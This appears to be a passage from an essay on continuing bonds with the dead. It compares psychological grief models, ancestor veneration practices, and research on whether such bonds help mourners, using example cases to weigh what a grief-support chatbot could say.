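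Mourners can't meet both sets of demands at once, so they alternate between them, confronting one while avoiding the other, which Stroebe and Schut call oscillation. They also need time off from both. In chronic grief, which resembles prolonged grief disorder, a person attends almost exclusively to the lost relationship. The opposite extreme, in which someone returns to work and persistently avoids facing the death, is a more controversial category. Whether a bond is healthy therefore depends partly on what else the mourner manages to do.

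A few minutes at the altar followed by a day's work looks like oscillation, and B's inability to work could mean that hers has stopped. Stroebe and Schut later added overload, the sense of having more to deal with than one can manage, because switching between two sources of stress doesn't help much if both are overwhelming. B may instead be overloaded, with debts or a sick relative to deal with as well as her grief. The model fits the altar less well because it treats time spent with the dead as time spent on loss, whereas the woman may experience it as ordinary family life.

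Simon Rubin, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, has a two-track model of bereavement that separates two questions older theories treated as one. Track I covers how a bereaved person is functioning, and Track II covers her relationship with the dead person. Christ and colleagues, including Rubin, list ten things to assess on each track. Track I includes anxiety, depression, physical complaints, self-esteem, work, and relations with family and friends. Track II includes how preoccupied the mourner is with the dead person, whether she idealises them, how close she feels to them, what conflicts remain, and how she feels when she talks about them.

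Most studies had counted a mourner as recovered once her symptoms declined. Rubin argues that her relationship with the dead can follow a different course, as it did in a study of parents whose babies had died of sudden infant death syndrome. B could have a warm, untroubled relationship with her mother and still need help because she can't work. Or the difficulty could lie in the relationship, if every conversation at the altar ends in guilt about how her mother died. C's quarrel with her brother belongs on both tracks, as a family problem and as a dispute over how the family should remember its dead. Clinicians can use the model to find good questions to ask, but it is less clear how much closeness or idealisation is too much, and the answer may depend on the culture.

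### Three claims of different strength

People who say they accept continuing bonds may mean any of three things.

Many people who cope well with a death keep a bond with the person who died, so having such a bond is not in itself a sign of illness. The studies of bereaved children and parents support this view, which is now part of most psychological models of grief.

Some kinds of bond help some people cope better, but the evidence for this is thinner. Graham (2025) interviewed eight bereaved adults for *I'm Going Through Another Phase… But I'm Taking Her With Me*. They found that some bonds gave temporary comfort and others worked more like a guide. But he had set out to learn how a bond had helped, so harm was less likely to come up. The systematic review *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* found that people mostly felt positive about their bonds, but were distressed when memories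 faded, when they could make no sense of the death, or when they could not control parts of the bond. The last of these is close to C's position. *To continue or relinquish bonds* (Stroebe and Schut, 2005) reviewed the research on outcomes and concluded that it did not show either keeping a bond or giving it up to be generally helpful.

*Bonds should be encouraged.* This is advice, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims. It appears in *Grief and grief support needs in Canada*, a recent research protocol, which describes the field as recognising that support "should help establish a new kind of relationship". Graham also reviewed 14 interview studies of counsellors, found that few of their techniques drew on continuing bonds, and called for better training. The first claim is enough to justify training counsellors not to treat a bond as a failure to recover, but training them to promote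 bonds in clients who don't have one would require evidence that doing so helps.

Klass anticipated this. He and Steffen describe how tempting it was to move from seeing bonds as pathological to seeing them as normal, and then as good. In 2006 he reminded readers of the journal *Death Studies* that he and his colleagues had never intended to replace old simplistic prescriptions with new ones. But he and Silverman were less careful in their 1996 introduction, where they wrote that the resolution of grief "involves a continuing bond". Taken literally, that would mean a mourner without a bond hasn't resolved her grief, which would replace the old prescription to give up the bond with a prescription to keep it.

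### Is the idea too broad to test?

Graham points out that the 1996 book never formally defined a continuing bond. If keeping a photograph, copying a father's manners and hearing his voice at night all count, almost everyone has a bond, and "bonds are normal" is true but not very informative. It is also hard to tell whether bonds help. In a 2014 overview that Graham cites, Root and Exline found that using the dead person's possessions and drawing comfort from memories were each associated with milder grief in some studies and more severe grief in others. Sampson (2020) calls for a clearer separation between measures of grief and measures of bonds. A woman may score high on both because she thinks about her mother all day, and the resulting correlation would not show whether the bond is making her worse.

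Klass and Steffen reply that the search for "adaptive" and "maladaptive" bonds is part of the problem, because researchers don't make clear who decides what is healthy. Bonds belong to families and cultures as well as individuals, and a questionnaire about one person's symptoms will miss much of that. Silverman and Klass went further and argued that quantitative methods rest on the same faulty assumptions as the letting-go model.

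This seems a good defence of the first claim, which needs only examples of people who keep a bond and are well. It doesn't support the second, because anyone who says that bonds help has to specify which bonds, for whom and compared with what. Most of the scholars in Klass and Steffen's collection also leave questions of diagnosis aside, so a chatbot trained only on their work would have little guidance for dealing with B. Root and Exline's own proposal is more useful. Paxton reports in *Future Directions Continuing Bonds Research* that they want researchers to define bonds more narrowly and to ask mourners what a bond means to them, whether they experience it as good or bad, what the relationship was like before the death, and what they believe about an afterlife.

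### What each claim would have a chatbot say to A

Suppose A has told the chatbot that she works, sleeps and sees her friends. If the chatbot relied on the first claim, it would answer her question by saying that many people who are doing well still talk to a parent who has died, and that nothing she describes suggests something is wrong with her.

Based on the second claim, the chatbot could add that some people find comfort in these conversations, and ask whether she does. It would not have grounds to say that the rite keeps her well, since she might be just as well without it.

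Under the third claim, the chatbot would urge her to keep going, and might suggest writing letters to her mother or making a memory box. Her partner has already told her how to grieve, and the chatbot would be giving her a second instruction, based on the opposite theory. The advice could also make it harder for her to stop if she ever wanted to.

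## Ancestor veneration: the dead as members of the family

Freud, Bowlby and the continuing-bonds researchers all ask what a relationship with the dead does for the person left behind. Families who venerate their ancestors often start instead from the belief that dead parents and grandparents still belong to the family, and that family members have obligations to each other. A woman may light incense because it is the anniversary, or because it has always been her job, without asking whether it helps her cope.

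*Perceptions of death and memory transmission among residents of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, an interview study, found that most participants thought of their rites as routine or natural. One survivor of the Hiroshima bombing was surprised when the interviewer asked why Obon, the Japanese summer festival for the ancestors, mattered to her. She had never considered it, and she mentioned gratitude and a feeling of connection only after some thought.

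*Ancestor veneration, funerals and afterlife beliefs* (Evans, Cooperman and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of adults in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In Vietnam, 96% had burned incense for their ancestors in the past year. Fewer people had told their ancestors about events in their lives: 45% in Vietnam, 38% in Taiwan and 37% in Japan. Almost everyone in Vietnam therefore burns incense, as the woman in the altar case does, and a large minority talk to their ancestors as she does, though probably not every morning.

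Asking her whether she is religious wouldn't reveal much. According to Pew Research Center's *Rituals honoring deceased ancestors vary widely in East and Southeast Asia* (2024), 59% of Japanese adults with no religious affiliation had offered their ancestors food or drink in the past year.

### What the living give and what they expect back

A Japanese household altar is usually a cabinet holding tablets with the names of the family's dead. The wife typically puts out rice or water each day. *Life After Death Today in the United States, Japan, and China* (Mathews, Yang and Kwong, 2023) describes the traditional timetable. The first 49 days are the most dangerous, because the dead person is still travelling to the other world and might stay behind as a ghost. The family then remembers them as an individual until the 33rd or at most the 50th anniversary, after which they merge into the household's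 collective ancestors. The rites are partly for the dead person's benefit. *Interpersonal Psychotherapy for Bereavement-Related Major Depressive Disorder in Japan* explains that a monk chants and relatives pray so that the dead person can reach a peaceful world without suffering.

In return, the ancestors look after the household. One housewife in her sixties told Mathews and colleagues that she asks her husband's ancestors, at the downstairs altar, to protect her son, who works in construction. Upstairs she keeps a separate altar with a photograph of her own mother and some of her mother's ashes. She feels closest to her mother but thinks the downstairs altar may matter more for now, because she is asking her husband's ancestors to watch over the children.

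In China, parents feed, clothe and house a son, and he looks after them when he grows up. Facts and Details' *Ancestor Veneration* describes a parent's death as changing only the form of this duty. At Qingming, the grave-sweeping festival in early April, descendants weed and clean the graves, offer food, and burn paper models of other goods to send them to the next world. A married daughter traditionally owes these services to her husband's parents. In *The Lived Experiences of Spousal Bereavement and Adjustment Among Older Chinese Immigrants*, a 78-year-old woman living in Calgary describes going back to China two years in a row to burn paper money at her husband's grave, so that he would have enough to live on.

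Vietnamese families hold a feast on the anniversary of a death, usually by the lunar calendar. Relatives cook dishes the dead person liked, set them on the altar and light incense to invite that person to eat. Once the incense has burned down, the family eats the food. An Englishman quoted in VnExpress' *Foreigners marvel at Vietnamese tradition of ancestor worship* went to several of these feasts with his wife's family, and now lights incense daily and makes offerings at each full moon. In a survey by Evans and colleagues, nearly eight in ten Vietnamese adults said an ancestor's spirit had helped them at some point. Few people in any of the five places surveyed felt that one had punished them.

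The Suku of southwestern Congo are much less polite to their dead. According to Kopytoff's *Ancestors as Elders in Africa* (1971), when a member of a lineage (a group of about 35 to 40 relatives) falls seriously ill, the head of the lineage and a few other old men go at night to the grave of someone older than any of them, or to a crossroads. They dig a small hole and put in wild mushrooms, roots or palm wine. Then they talk to the dead much as they would to living people. They ask forgiveness for anything they have done wrong, but they also complain that other lineages are prospering while theirs is dying, and demand to know why the dead aren't looking after them properly. Before the yearly hunts, they scold the dead for not providing enough meat.

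The Suku have no separate word for "ancestor". They use *bambuta* for everyone in the lineage older than the speaker, alive or dead. Young men who want luck in the hunt plead and complain to living elders, just as old men do at the graves of their own elders. Kopytoff concluded that Western anthropologists had imposed a sharp line between the living and the dead on people who cared more about seniority.

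The anthropologist James Brain has objected, most recently in *The authority of ancestors*, that people can notice a distinction without having a word for it. He seems right, since Kopytoff himself reports that the Suku think the dead are more knowledgeable and powerful than the living. But Kopytoff's argument also rests on how the Suku behave, because they treat living and dead elders in much the same way.

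### The Tokyo widows

Psychiatrists have long wondered whether these practices also help the mourner. In *Mourning in Japan*, Yamamoto and colleagues (1969) interviewed 20 widows in Tokyo during acute grief. Most held traditional beliefs about the presence of the dead. These women were less depressed and anxious than the others and accepted their loss more easily. Yamamoto and his colleagues suggested that ancestor worship helps people adapt to a death.

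The study is too small to show this. If most of the 20 widows held the beliefs, at most nine did not. Severe depression may also cause a woman to lose her faith in the rites, rather than the loss of faith causing the depression. Becker (2023), in *Utilizing the spirituality of funeral rituals for post-pandemic grief recovery*, is sympathetic to ritual but reports a mixed result from a second comparison, with widows whom the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes had studied in London. The Japanese widows seemed better able to accept the death, but they were no less depressed or sleepless.

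*Description and Impact of Encounters with Deceased Partners or Spouses* (Penberthy, 2023) includes a table of earlier studies, which lists 90% of the Tokyo widows as reporting contact with their husbands. These women seem to have had less trouble than the Londoners in accepting the death, whereas we would expect them to have had more if feeling a dead husband's presence meant refusing to believe he had died.

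Picken (2016), in *Japanese mourning*, uses this study to contrast two civilisations, but the other studies in Penberthy's tables make his claim about American widows hard to believe. He writes that Japanese widows soon behaved as if they were still living with their husbands, while American widows gave no sign of thinking of theirs as alive in any sense. About a month after the death, 73% of Parkes's London widows reported contact, as did 82% of widowed people in Gothenburg and 74% in a Norwegian sample. Two American studies found 50% and 63%. The researchers asked different questions at different times, so the figures can't be used to rank countries, but many widowed people clearly have these experiences in places without household altars.

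Widows differ more in how easily they can explain the experience. A Tokyo widow who believed in the presence of the dead had an explanation that her neighbours would recognise. *The presence of the dead*, based partly on interviews with widows in Leicester, found that they could explain the contact either as psychological or as real, and that a widow might use both explanations in a single conversation.

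### Do the dead hear?

People who keep the rites disagree about whether the dead are present, and Chinese thinkers were already writing about the question more than two thousand years ago. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, describe sacrificing to the spirits "as if" they were present. When a student asks how to serve the spirits, Confucius answers that the student can't yet serve the living. Some readers take this as polite agnosticism. But in the "as if" passage, Confucius also says that if he doesn't take part in a sacrifice himself, it is as though he had not sacrificed. This can be read as telling people to pay full attention, while leaving open whether the spirits are there.

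Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, said more explicitly that sacrifice gives form to remembrance and longing. He wrote that educated people understand it as part of human life, while ordinary people think they are serving ghosts, and that both perform the same ceremony. He also defended ending the so-called three years of mourning for a parent in the twenty-fifth month. He admitted that the grief was not over by then, but argued that the living have to return to ordinary life. The sacrifices continued after mourning ended, so Xunzi would have had the woman in the altar case put away her mourning clothes by now and keep the altar.

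Some of the people Mathews and colleagues interviewed sound much like Xunzi. A salaryman in his fifties talks to his ancestors at Obon but doubts that they hear him. His wife thinks she can communicate with her dead father. The couple argue about plenty of other things but have never argued about this. Others are harder to place. A computer programmer who lost her husband twenty years ago thinks there is only nothingness after death, yet she is completely sure she will meet him again, and she knows she is contradicting herself and doesn't mind.

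Adam Seligman, Robert Weller, Michael Puett and Bennett Simon argue in *Ritual and Its Consequences* (2008) that ritual creates a shared "as if" world, which people can enter together without agreeing on what is true. This describes the salaryman and his wife very well. It is less convincing for the many Vietnamese who say an ancestor has helped them, and telling them that they are only acting as if it had would be condescending. A chatbot can't tell from the incense what the woman in the altar case believes, so it would have to ask her before deciding what to say about whether her mother hears.

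### Traditions that keep the dead at a distance

The Englishman in Vietnam says that people in England only cherish memories of when the dead were alive. Ooms opens *The Religion of the Household*, a study of Japanese ancestor worship, with the Dutch scholar Gerardus van der Leeuw's similar view that Westerners tend to erase their dead. Yet Catholic families pay for masses and light candles for dead relatives. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Sociocultural Influences* (1984), traditional Greek and Portuguese communities expect widows to grieve for the rest of their lives. Jomo Kenyatta, later Kenya's first president, wrote in 1938 that the Kikuyu did not worship their ancestors but had "communion" with them. To explain this to Europeans, he pointed to their own custom of leaving an empty chair at the table for a dead relative.

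Many peoples outside the West keep the dead at a distance. Traditional Navajo mourning lasts four days, after which people avoid speaking the dead person's name for fear of drawing back a ghost. In a 1959 essay, the anthropologist David Mandelbaum described the Hopi of Arizona as holding small, quick funerals and wanting to put the individual out of mind, though they welcome the dead as a group in the form of rain clouds. In 1972, however, the psychiatrist William Matchett described Hopi women who repeatedly saw dead relatives.

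Beliefs about the dead also vary within Africa. Kopytoff notes that the Tiv of Nigeria think the dead have no effect on the living. The Songye of Congo respect their living elders, but the relationship doesn't last long after death because they believe the dead are reborn in their own grandchildren.

Jewish law sets out mourning in stages: seven days at home, then a less strict period up to the thirtieth day, and up to twelve months for a parent. The Talmud warns against grieving beyond the proper measure. But families also light a candle every year on the anniversary of the death, so the tradition limits mourning but not remembrance, much as Xunzi did.

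Muslims disagree about how much contact with the dead is permissible. Many visit the graves of relatives and saints, and some ask saints to intercede for them. Others consider such requests idolatry, and Saudi forces demolished tombs in Medina in the 1920s for this reason.

Even people who share a religion may grieve in opposite ways. In a 1988 article, the anthropologist Unni Wikan compared Muslims in Cairo and northern Bali. In Cairo, friends expected a bereaved mother to weep and wail, and thought it bad for her to hold grief in. In Bali, mourners tried to stay cheerful because people believed that sadness damaged the mourner's health and could spread to others. A chatbot told only that a user is Muslim could give someone from Bali advice suited to Cairo.

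### Burdens, ghosts and people who no longer believe

The Institute of Medicine report says that people within a culture often differ from one another as much as cultures do, and advises clinicians to ask mourners what they believe. The interviews in Mathews and colleagues' book show why. A childless teacher in her sixties puts a bowl of rice on the altar for her husband's ancestors and finds it annoying. She would love to talk to her own parents, but sees no reason to look after people who had nothing to do with her as a child. Another woman, in her seventies, did not want to share a grave with her husband, who had never gone to a movie with her in all their married life. She wanted to be with her mother. Her daughter thought the family would probably bury her with him anyway.

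In Korea, the eldest son's household traditionally hosts *jesa*, the ancestral rites, so he bears the expense and responsibility, and his wife does much of the cooking. In 2022 Sungkyunkwan, the country's leading Confucian institution, tried to reduce the work by announcing that a holiday table needs no fried food and no more than about nine dishes.

The dead can also be frightening. Heonik Kwon's *Ghosts of War in Vietnam* (2008) describes how villagers distinguish ancestors, whom a family can feed at its altar, from the wandering ghosts of people who died violently or far from home. The war left many such ghosts, and families make offerings to them outside the house. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, according to an AFP report in Dawn, survivors saw ghosts where shops had stood, and many turned to exorcists. Psychiatrists attributed the sightings to fear after the disaster. A user who writes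 that her dead brother has come back may be terrified, and a warm reply about the value of staying connected could make things worse.

Some people keep the rites without believing in them. A retired newspaper reporter and his wife told Mathews and colleagues that having a priest in to chant was a pain but had to be done. They laughed at the idea that their parents might come to meet them when they die. Their son will not take over the altar. Nobody in another family had room for its large altar, so they bought a smaller one, and the priest was understanding about it. The woman who described this disliked the new altar because it looked like a toy.

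So C (unwilling) is not alone, and her doubts don't make her less Vietnamese or less of a daughter. Her brother's view is also only one of those found within the tradition. Vietnamese custom often makes the eldest son responsible for the altar, and if he is the eldest, an aunt might well ask why he isn't lighting the incense himself.

### Rome and the Chinese rites

For roughly three centuries, the Catholic Church struggled over whether converts could keep honouring their ancestors. Matteo Ricci, an Italian Jesuit who settled in China in the 1580s, read the Confucian classics and concluded that the offerings expressed respect and were not idolatry. Dominicans and Franciscans who arrived in the 1630s saw people asking their ancestors for favours, and disagreed. In 1645, officials in Rome banned the rites as a Dominican had described them, and in 1656 they permitted the rites as a Jesuit had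 described them. They later explained that both rulings were in force and that the facts determined which one applied.

In 1700 the Jesuits in Beijing asked the Kangxi emperor about the ancestral ceremonies, and he confirmed that they honoured the dead and were not requests for protection. Pope Clement XI still prohibited them in 1704 and again in 1715. Kangxi replied that no Westerner understood Chinese books well enough to judge, and that missionaries should no longer preach in China. In 1742 Benedict XIV forbade further debate and required missionaries to swear to obey.

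In 1791 the Korean authorities executed two Catholic converts, Yun Ji-chung and Kwon Sang-yeon, for burning their families' ancestral tablets. Evans and colleagues note that hostility to the ancestor rites was also one reason Vietnamese Christians were persecuted in the nineteenth century.

In 1939, under Pius XII, the Church reversed itself and allowed Catholics to bow before the dead and their tablets. The official reason was that customs had changed and the ceremonies now had only a civil meaning, and the Church did not admit that Ricci had been right. It extended the permission to Vietnam in 1964, and 86% of Vietnamese Christians now say they have burned incense for their ancestors in the past year.

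The Church had more right to rule than most outsiders, since the converts were its own members. But it reached opposite conclusions depending on who had described the rites. A chatbot that hears about the altar only from the woman's partner similarly depends on one person's description. The officials also needed to know whether the ceremonies were religious or civil, a question many participants had no reason to ask. Survey researchers still have trouble with this distinction. Evans told Religion News Service that the usual translations of "religion" suggest organised faiths such as Christianity. In Taiwan, only 11% of adults call religion very important to them, but 36% say that the spirit of an ancestor has visited them.

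### Is the rite a continuing bond?

Researchers now often describe ancestor veneration in psychological terms. *Mourners' Dissatisfaction with Funerals May Influence Their Subsequent Medical/Welfare Expenses* calls the monthly services at Japanese home altars "continuing bonds" rituals and credits them with helping widows overcome grief. *Taiwanese family members' bereavement experience following an expected death*, a review, treats continuing the relationship with the dead person as central to how people in Taiwan live with a death.

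The term leaves out a good deal of ancestor veneration. Psychologists usually mean a bond with someone the mourner knew and loved. The teacher with the bowl of rice has no such bond with her husband's ancestors, but she has still done her duty by them. The term also implies that the mourner is the one who benefits, whereas the widow from Calgary went to China because she thought her husband needed money. And a bond belongs to one person, but a Suku elder at the graveside speaks for his whole lineage and goes whether or not he misses the man buried there.

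Psychologists can answer that a practice may have effects its participants don't intend. People hold weddings to get married, but a sociologist can still study how weddings affect friendships. The comparison with ancestor veneration has already helped Klass in his work with bereaved parents, and it can keep a clinician who has never seen a household altar from being alarmed by one.

The psychological description may fit better now than it once did. Morioka (1984), in *Ancestor Worship in Contemporary Japan*, found that after the Second World War the rites served less to establish a family's status and more to remember and console particular people. Mathews and colleagues see the same trend continuing. The term "continuing bond" seems to suit another of the Calgary immigrants, an 82-year-old who has written her husband a letter every year since he died 15 years ago.

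This is a good defence of comparing the two, but it doesn't justify replacing the mourner's reasons with the psychologist's. Suppose a woman says she owes her dead mother incense, and a chatbot replies that the rite is a healthy way of coping. Researchers have compared bereaved people in China and the United States to see whether keeping a bond with the dead helps, and the chatbot may turn out to be right. But it would have approved of the rite for a reason she never gave. If the incense stopped making her feel better, that reason would no longer apply, but she might still think she owed it to her mother.

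## Does an ongoing bond help or harm the bereaved?

The woman in the altar case may light incense because she owes it to her mother, whatever it does for her own state of mind. Her partner thinks the rite is holding her back. Researchers can test that claim because it is about the rite's effects, and many have tried, but their results conflict.

Sampson reviewed 16 studies and found that about as many linked stronger bonds to better adjustment as to worse. Hewson, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) were more positive in *The impact of continuing bonds following bereavement*, which drew on 79 studies of some 13,000 people. They concluded that bonds comfort most mourners and distress a minority, and that clinicians shouldn't discourage these bonds.

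The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Sampson mostly compared grief scores, while nearly half of the studies in the larger review were qualitative, and many of their participants described what they gained from the bond. Someone can draw comfort from a bond and still be grief-stricken. In a British study of 135 people who had lost a parent in childhood, a stronger bond was weakly associated with better general functioning and also with more active grief. Hewson and her co-authors summarised the quantitative results in words without calculating an average effect, so we can't tell from their review how large any benefit is.

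Researchers questioned people only once in 11 of Sampson's 16 studies and followed them over time in the other five. Kathleen Lalande and George Bonanno (2006) compared mourners in the United States and China. In *Continuing bonds and grief* (2006), Boelen, Stroebe and colleagues studied people in the Netherlands with various kinds of loss. Nigel Field and Margaret Stroebe each led a team that followed widowed people, and Simon Rubin and a colleague followed Israeli parents whose sons had died in war.

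| Study | Participants | Timing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lalande and Bonanno (2006) | 61 in the US, 58 in China | 4 and 18 months after the death | Stronger bonds went with poorer adjustment in the US and better adjustment in China |
| Boelen and colleagues | 56 in the Netherlands | Bonds at 7–12 months, symptoms then and 9 months later | Recovering memories strongly predicted later grief, but using the dead person's possessions did not |
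| Field and colleagues (2003) | 39 widowed people in the US | Grief over 5 years, bonds only at 5 years | Stronger bonds went with more severe grief |
| Stroebe and colleagues (2012) | 60 widowed people in Germany | From 4–7 months to 2 years | Strong bonds went with lasting grief only after unexpected deaths |
| Rubin and Shechory-Stahl (2013) | 6 parents in Israel | 10 years | All kept a bond, and those who improved had richer, more positive memories |

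### Mourners in the United States and China

In Lalande and Bonanno's study, people who reported stronger bonds at four months were better adjusted at 18 months in the Chinese group but more poorly adjusted in the American group. This doesn't show that Chinese mourners recover better or keep stronger bonds than Americans.

Bonanno's own explanation concerns what survivors are expected to do after a death. In Teachers College's *Good Grief*, he points to the paper goods that Chinese families burn for the dead. For these families, he says, dealing with the loss "was not about a psychological experience". He thinks Americans who keep a bond generally fare badly, but suspects they might cope better if they thought about loss differently. If he is right, an American widow may feel she is failing to move on when she keeps the same strong bond that a Chinese widow's family expects.

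The explanation is appealing, and writers on culture and grief often cite the study, but it rests on 119 people. In a group of 58, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. An observed correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.52. Two groups this small can suggest that an association runs in opposite directions, but they can't give a reliable estimate of its strength in either country.

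Another problem is that Lalande and Bonanno used a version of the Continuing Bonds Scale, a questionnaire they criticised for leaving out concrete, active ways of keeping a bond, such as setting up an altar at home. The study people are most likely to cite in defence of the woman's altar therefore provides little evidence about altars. It mostly concerns memories, feelings and a sense of the dead person's influence, the side of mourning that Bonanno thinks matters less in China.

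In the Chinese study, people's closeness to the dead at four months can't have been caused by how well they were doing at 18 months. But something else could have caused both. For example, an attentive family may help a widow keep up the relationship with her husband and also help her with the rest of her life.

A related study makes the American result harder to interpret. In *Grief processing and deliberate grief avoidance*, Bonanno, Papa, Lalande and colleagues looked at people in the same two countries who had lost a spouse or a child, also at four and 18 months. *Resilience in Cancer Patients*, which summarises the study, gives the samples as 68 Americans and 78 Chinese, and reports that processing the loss and deliberately avoiding it both predicted poor long-term adjustment among the Americans. Both habits may be harmful, or people who were suffering more may have done more of everything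 to do with grief. Greater suffering could likewise have led people to keep a bond.

The Chinese participants in that study also changed more over time. According to *Predictors of Emotional Adjustment and Posttraumatic Growth Following Bereavement* (Tao, 2014), they were slightly more distressed than the Americans at four months and reported worse health, but by 18 months they were less depressed and the difference in health had disappeared. A researcher who measured only at four months would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which group was coping better.

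### Types of bond

Field explained the conflicting results by proposing that some bonds help and others don't. In 2010 he and Filanosky surveyed 502 bereaved Americans. People who had lost someone to violence, or who felt responsible for the death, reported more externalised bonds (illusions and hallucinations of the dead person) and fewer internalised ones (the dead person as a guide or source of comfort). Among 354 bereaved parents in 11 countries, Scholtes and Browne (2015) found that internalised bonds went with milder grief and externalised bonds with more intense grief. In Field's own sample, however, both kinds correlated with symptoms of complicated grief.

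A much smaller study probably matters more for the altar case. Field and colleagues (2013) interviewed 28 mothers whose children had died. Mothers who had illusions or hallucinations of the child were more distressed, but mothers who believed that the child was aware of them, or spoke to them in dreams, were not. A study this small could easily miss a moderate association, so the result is more a reason for future studies to separate such beliefs from hallucinations than proof that the beliefs are harmless.

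Boelen's results don't fit the theory well. Recovering memories, which is about as ordinary and inward as a bond can be, predicted more severe grief nine months later, even after the researchers controlled for its initial severity. Using the dead person's possessions was a weak predictor. Hewson and her co-authors cite this study, along with two others, as evidence that possessions are worse than memories, which seems to be a mistake. They also cite Lalande and Bonanno as evidence that bonds heighten grief, but only the American half of that study supports this.

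Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Hewson and colleagues describe a 2004 study of widows by Field and Friedrichs, in which using the bond with the husband to cope was associated with worse mood soon after the death but better mood later. In Stroebe's German sample, people with strong bonds began with more grief whether or not they had expected the death. Their grief fell within two years to the level of those who had let go if they had expected the death, but stayed higher if they hadn't. A therapist who saw only the first few months would have advised both groups to loosen the bond, although those who had expected the death would not have needed to.

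### Sensing the dead person's presence

In 1971 Dewi Rees, a general practitioner, published interviews with 293 widowed people in mid-Wales. Nearly half had sensed, seen, heard or felt their dead spouse. Most of them found it helpful, and fewer than a third had told anyone. Smaller studies of widowed people in Tokyo, London and Gothenburg found higher rates. An experience this common can't by itself be a sign of illness, but it could still be more common among people who are doing badly.

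Epstein, Kalus and Berger (2006) studied 45 widowed people in Britain and found no link between sensing their dead spouse's presence and adjustment. The participants interpreted the experience in very different ways, which the researchers thought explained the lack of an overall pattern. Dreaming of the dead person and yearning for them were associated with what the researchers called pathological grief.

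Kamp and colleagues (2022) found that, at six months, bereaved people who had such experiences were lonelier and had more symptoms of prolonged grief and post-traumatic stress than those without them. By 18 months, bereavement-related distress had declined similarly in both groups. If the experiences were prolonging distress, it should have declined more slowly in the people who had them. Kamp's group suggest that such bonds may be a form of grief, which would explain why they are more common among people who are grieving more intensely.

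The experience can still be dreadful. Women who had miscarried or lost a baby around birth sometimes felt the baby move as if they were still pregnant, and found it very distressing. In a survey of people bereaved by suicide, 4.8% described their spiritual experiences of the dead person as harmful, and one respondent feared the person was unhappy and stuck in limbo. Hewson and her co-authors also found that many people hid such experiences because they expected others to think them mad. Some of the distress that researchers attribute to the bond may therefore come from other people's reactions, or from worrying about how others will react.

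### Why the correlations mislead

Strong bonds may accompany severe grief because people in more pain turn to the dead more often. If a widower who can't sleep talks to his late wife at night, a questionnaire may show a strong bond and severe grief, but not whether talking to her makes him worse or is the only thing that helps. The encouraging results have the same problem. In Field's study, bereaved mothers who found the bond more comforting than distressing had milder grief, but perhaps they could take comfort in it because their grief was milder.

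*The Role of Unfinished Business in the Relationship Between Attachment Style and Grief* describes a study in which bereaved people were questioned twice, three months apart. Those who were anxiously attached to the dead person had more severe grief when first questioned. This anxiety did not directly predict how severe their grief was three months later, but unresolved conflicts with the dead person did.

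Questionnaires for bonds and for grief also overlap. Some assessments of complicated grief include hearing the dead person's voice, which the Continuing Bonds Scale would count as an externalised bond. Suppose a bond questionnaire has two yes-or-no items, "I talk to her" and "I long for her", and a grief questionnaire also has two, "I can't work" and "I long for her". Eight mourners each give a different combination of answers to the three distinct questions, so talking to the dead person has no connection with being unable to work. Yet the people who score 2 for bonds average 1.5 for grief, those who score 1 average 1, and those who score 0 average 0.5. The correlation between the two questionnaires is 0.5, but it falls to zero if the shared item is removed from the bond score.

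Longer questionnaires reduce the effect. If two questionnaires each had ten unrelated items and shared two of them, the correlation would be 0.2, still large enough for a researcher with a few hundred participants to report as a finding. When Boelen's team removed overlapping items from their grief measure, such as one about thinking of the dead person a great deal, the correlation fell. But in an earlier study, grief and bonds remained substantially correlated after researchers reduced the overlap, so shared items explain only part of the correlation.

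The circumstances of the death can also affect both scores. Hopf and colleagues found in their German sample, as Field had, that externalised bonds were linked to the cause of death and to feeling responsible for it. A man who found his brother's body may keep seeing it for years and also grieve badly, without either causing the other. Closeness to the person who died matters as well. In Field's 2003 study, widowed people who had been happier in their marriages reported stronger bonds five years later, and the researchers suggested that some might also report more grief as a tribute to the marriage.

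Time since the death can produce a correlation in much the same way. If grief and the bond are both most intense in the early months, a survey that mixes recent widows with women widowed ten years ago will show a correlation between them even if neither affects the other. None of the studies Sampson reviewed controlled for earlier losses, though in one of them 59% of participants had had another major loss. None recorded whether people had received treatment for their grief.

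### Culture, control and acceptance of the death

Yang's *Predicting Psychological Adjustment in Grief* (2024) challenges the usual reading of Lalande and Bonanno's smaller study, that a bond helps when it fits the surrounding culture. Yang surveyed 446 Americans and 433 Koreans who had lost someone within the past year. She redefined externalised bonds to exclude hallucinations and include outward actions, such as visiting the grave, keeping belongings, lighting incense and offering food to the dead. If cultural fit were what mattered, these bonds should have gone with better adjustment in Korea, where such rites are traditional.

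Outward bonds went with higher psychological well-being only in the United States, where Yang had expected them to go with worse adjustment. After she allowed for distress, social support and how people made sense of the death, Americans who scored one standard deviation higher on outward bonds scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on well-being. Adding both kinds of bond improved the prediction of well-being by 2 percentage points in the American sample and by about 1 in the Korean one, where the improvement was not statistically significant. The Americans also reported stronger bonds of both kinds.

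Yang's results don't refute the idea of cultural fit, because she questioned people only once and couldn't establish that her questionnaires measured the same things in both countries. But a simple version of the idea would not have predicted her results, or the mixed findings she describes from Chinese samples, in which externalised bonds went with worse adjustment in some studies and better in another. *Taiwanese family members' bereavement experience following an expected death* still leaves it to future research to find out whether keeping up the relationship helps people in Chinese culture. Evidence on the rites themselves is limited. *Mourning rituals impact grief outcomes in East and Southeast Asia* (2025) found only ten studies that reported on both post-funeral rituals and grief outcomes.

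Country may also be the wrong unit of comparison. The woman at the altar lives in Australia, in a Vietnamese family, with a partner who disapproves. Mourners in Hewson's review complained that other people thought they should move on. The views of the people she lives with may plausibly affect her more than the prevailing views in Australia or Vietnam, but studies that compare countries can't test this.

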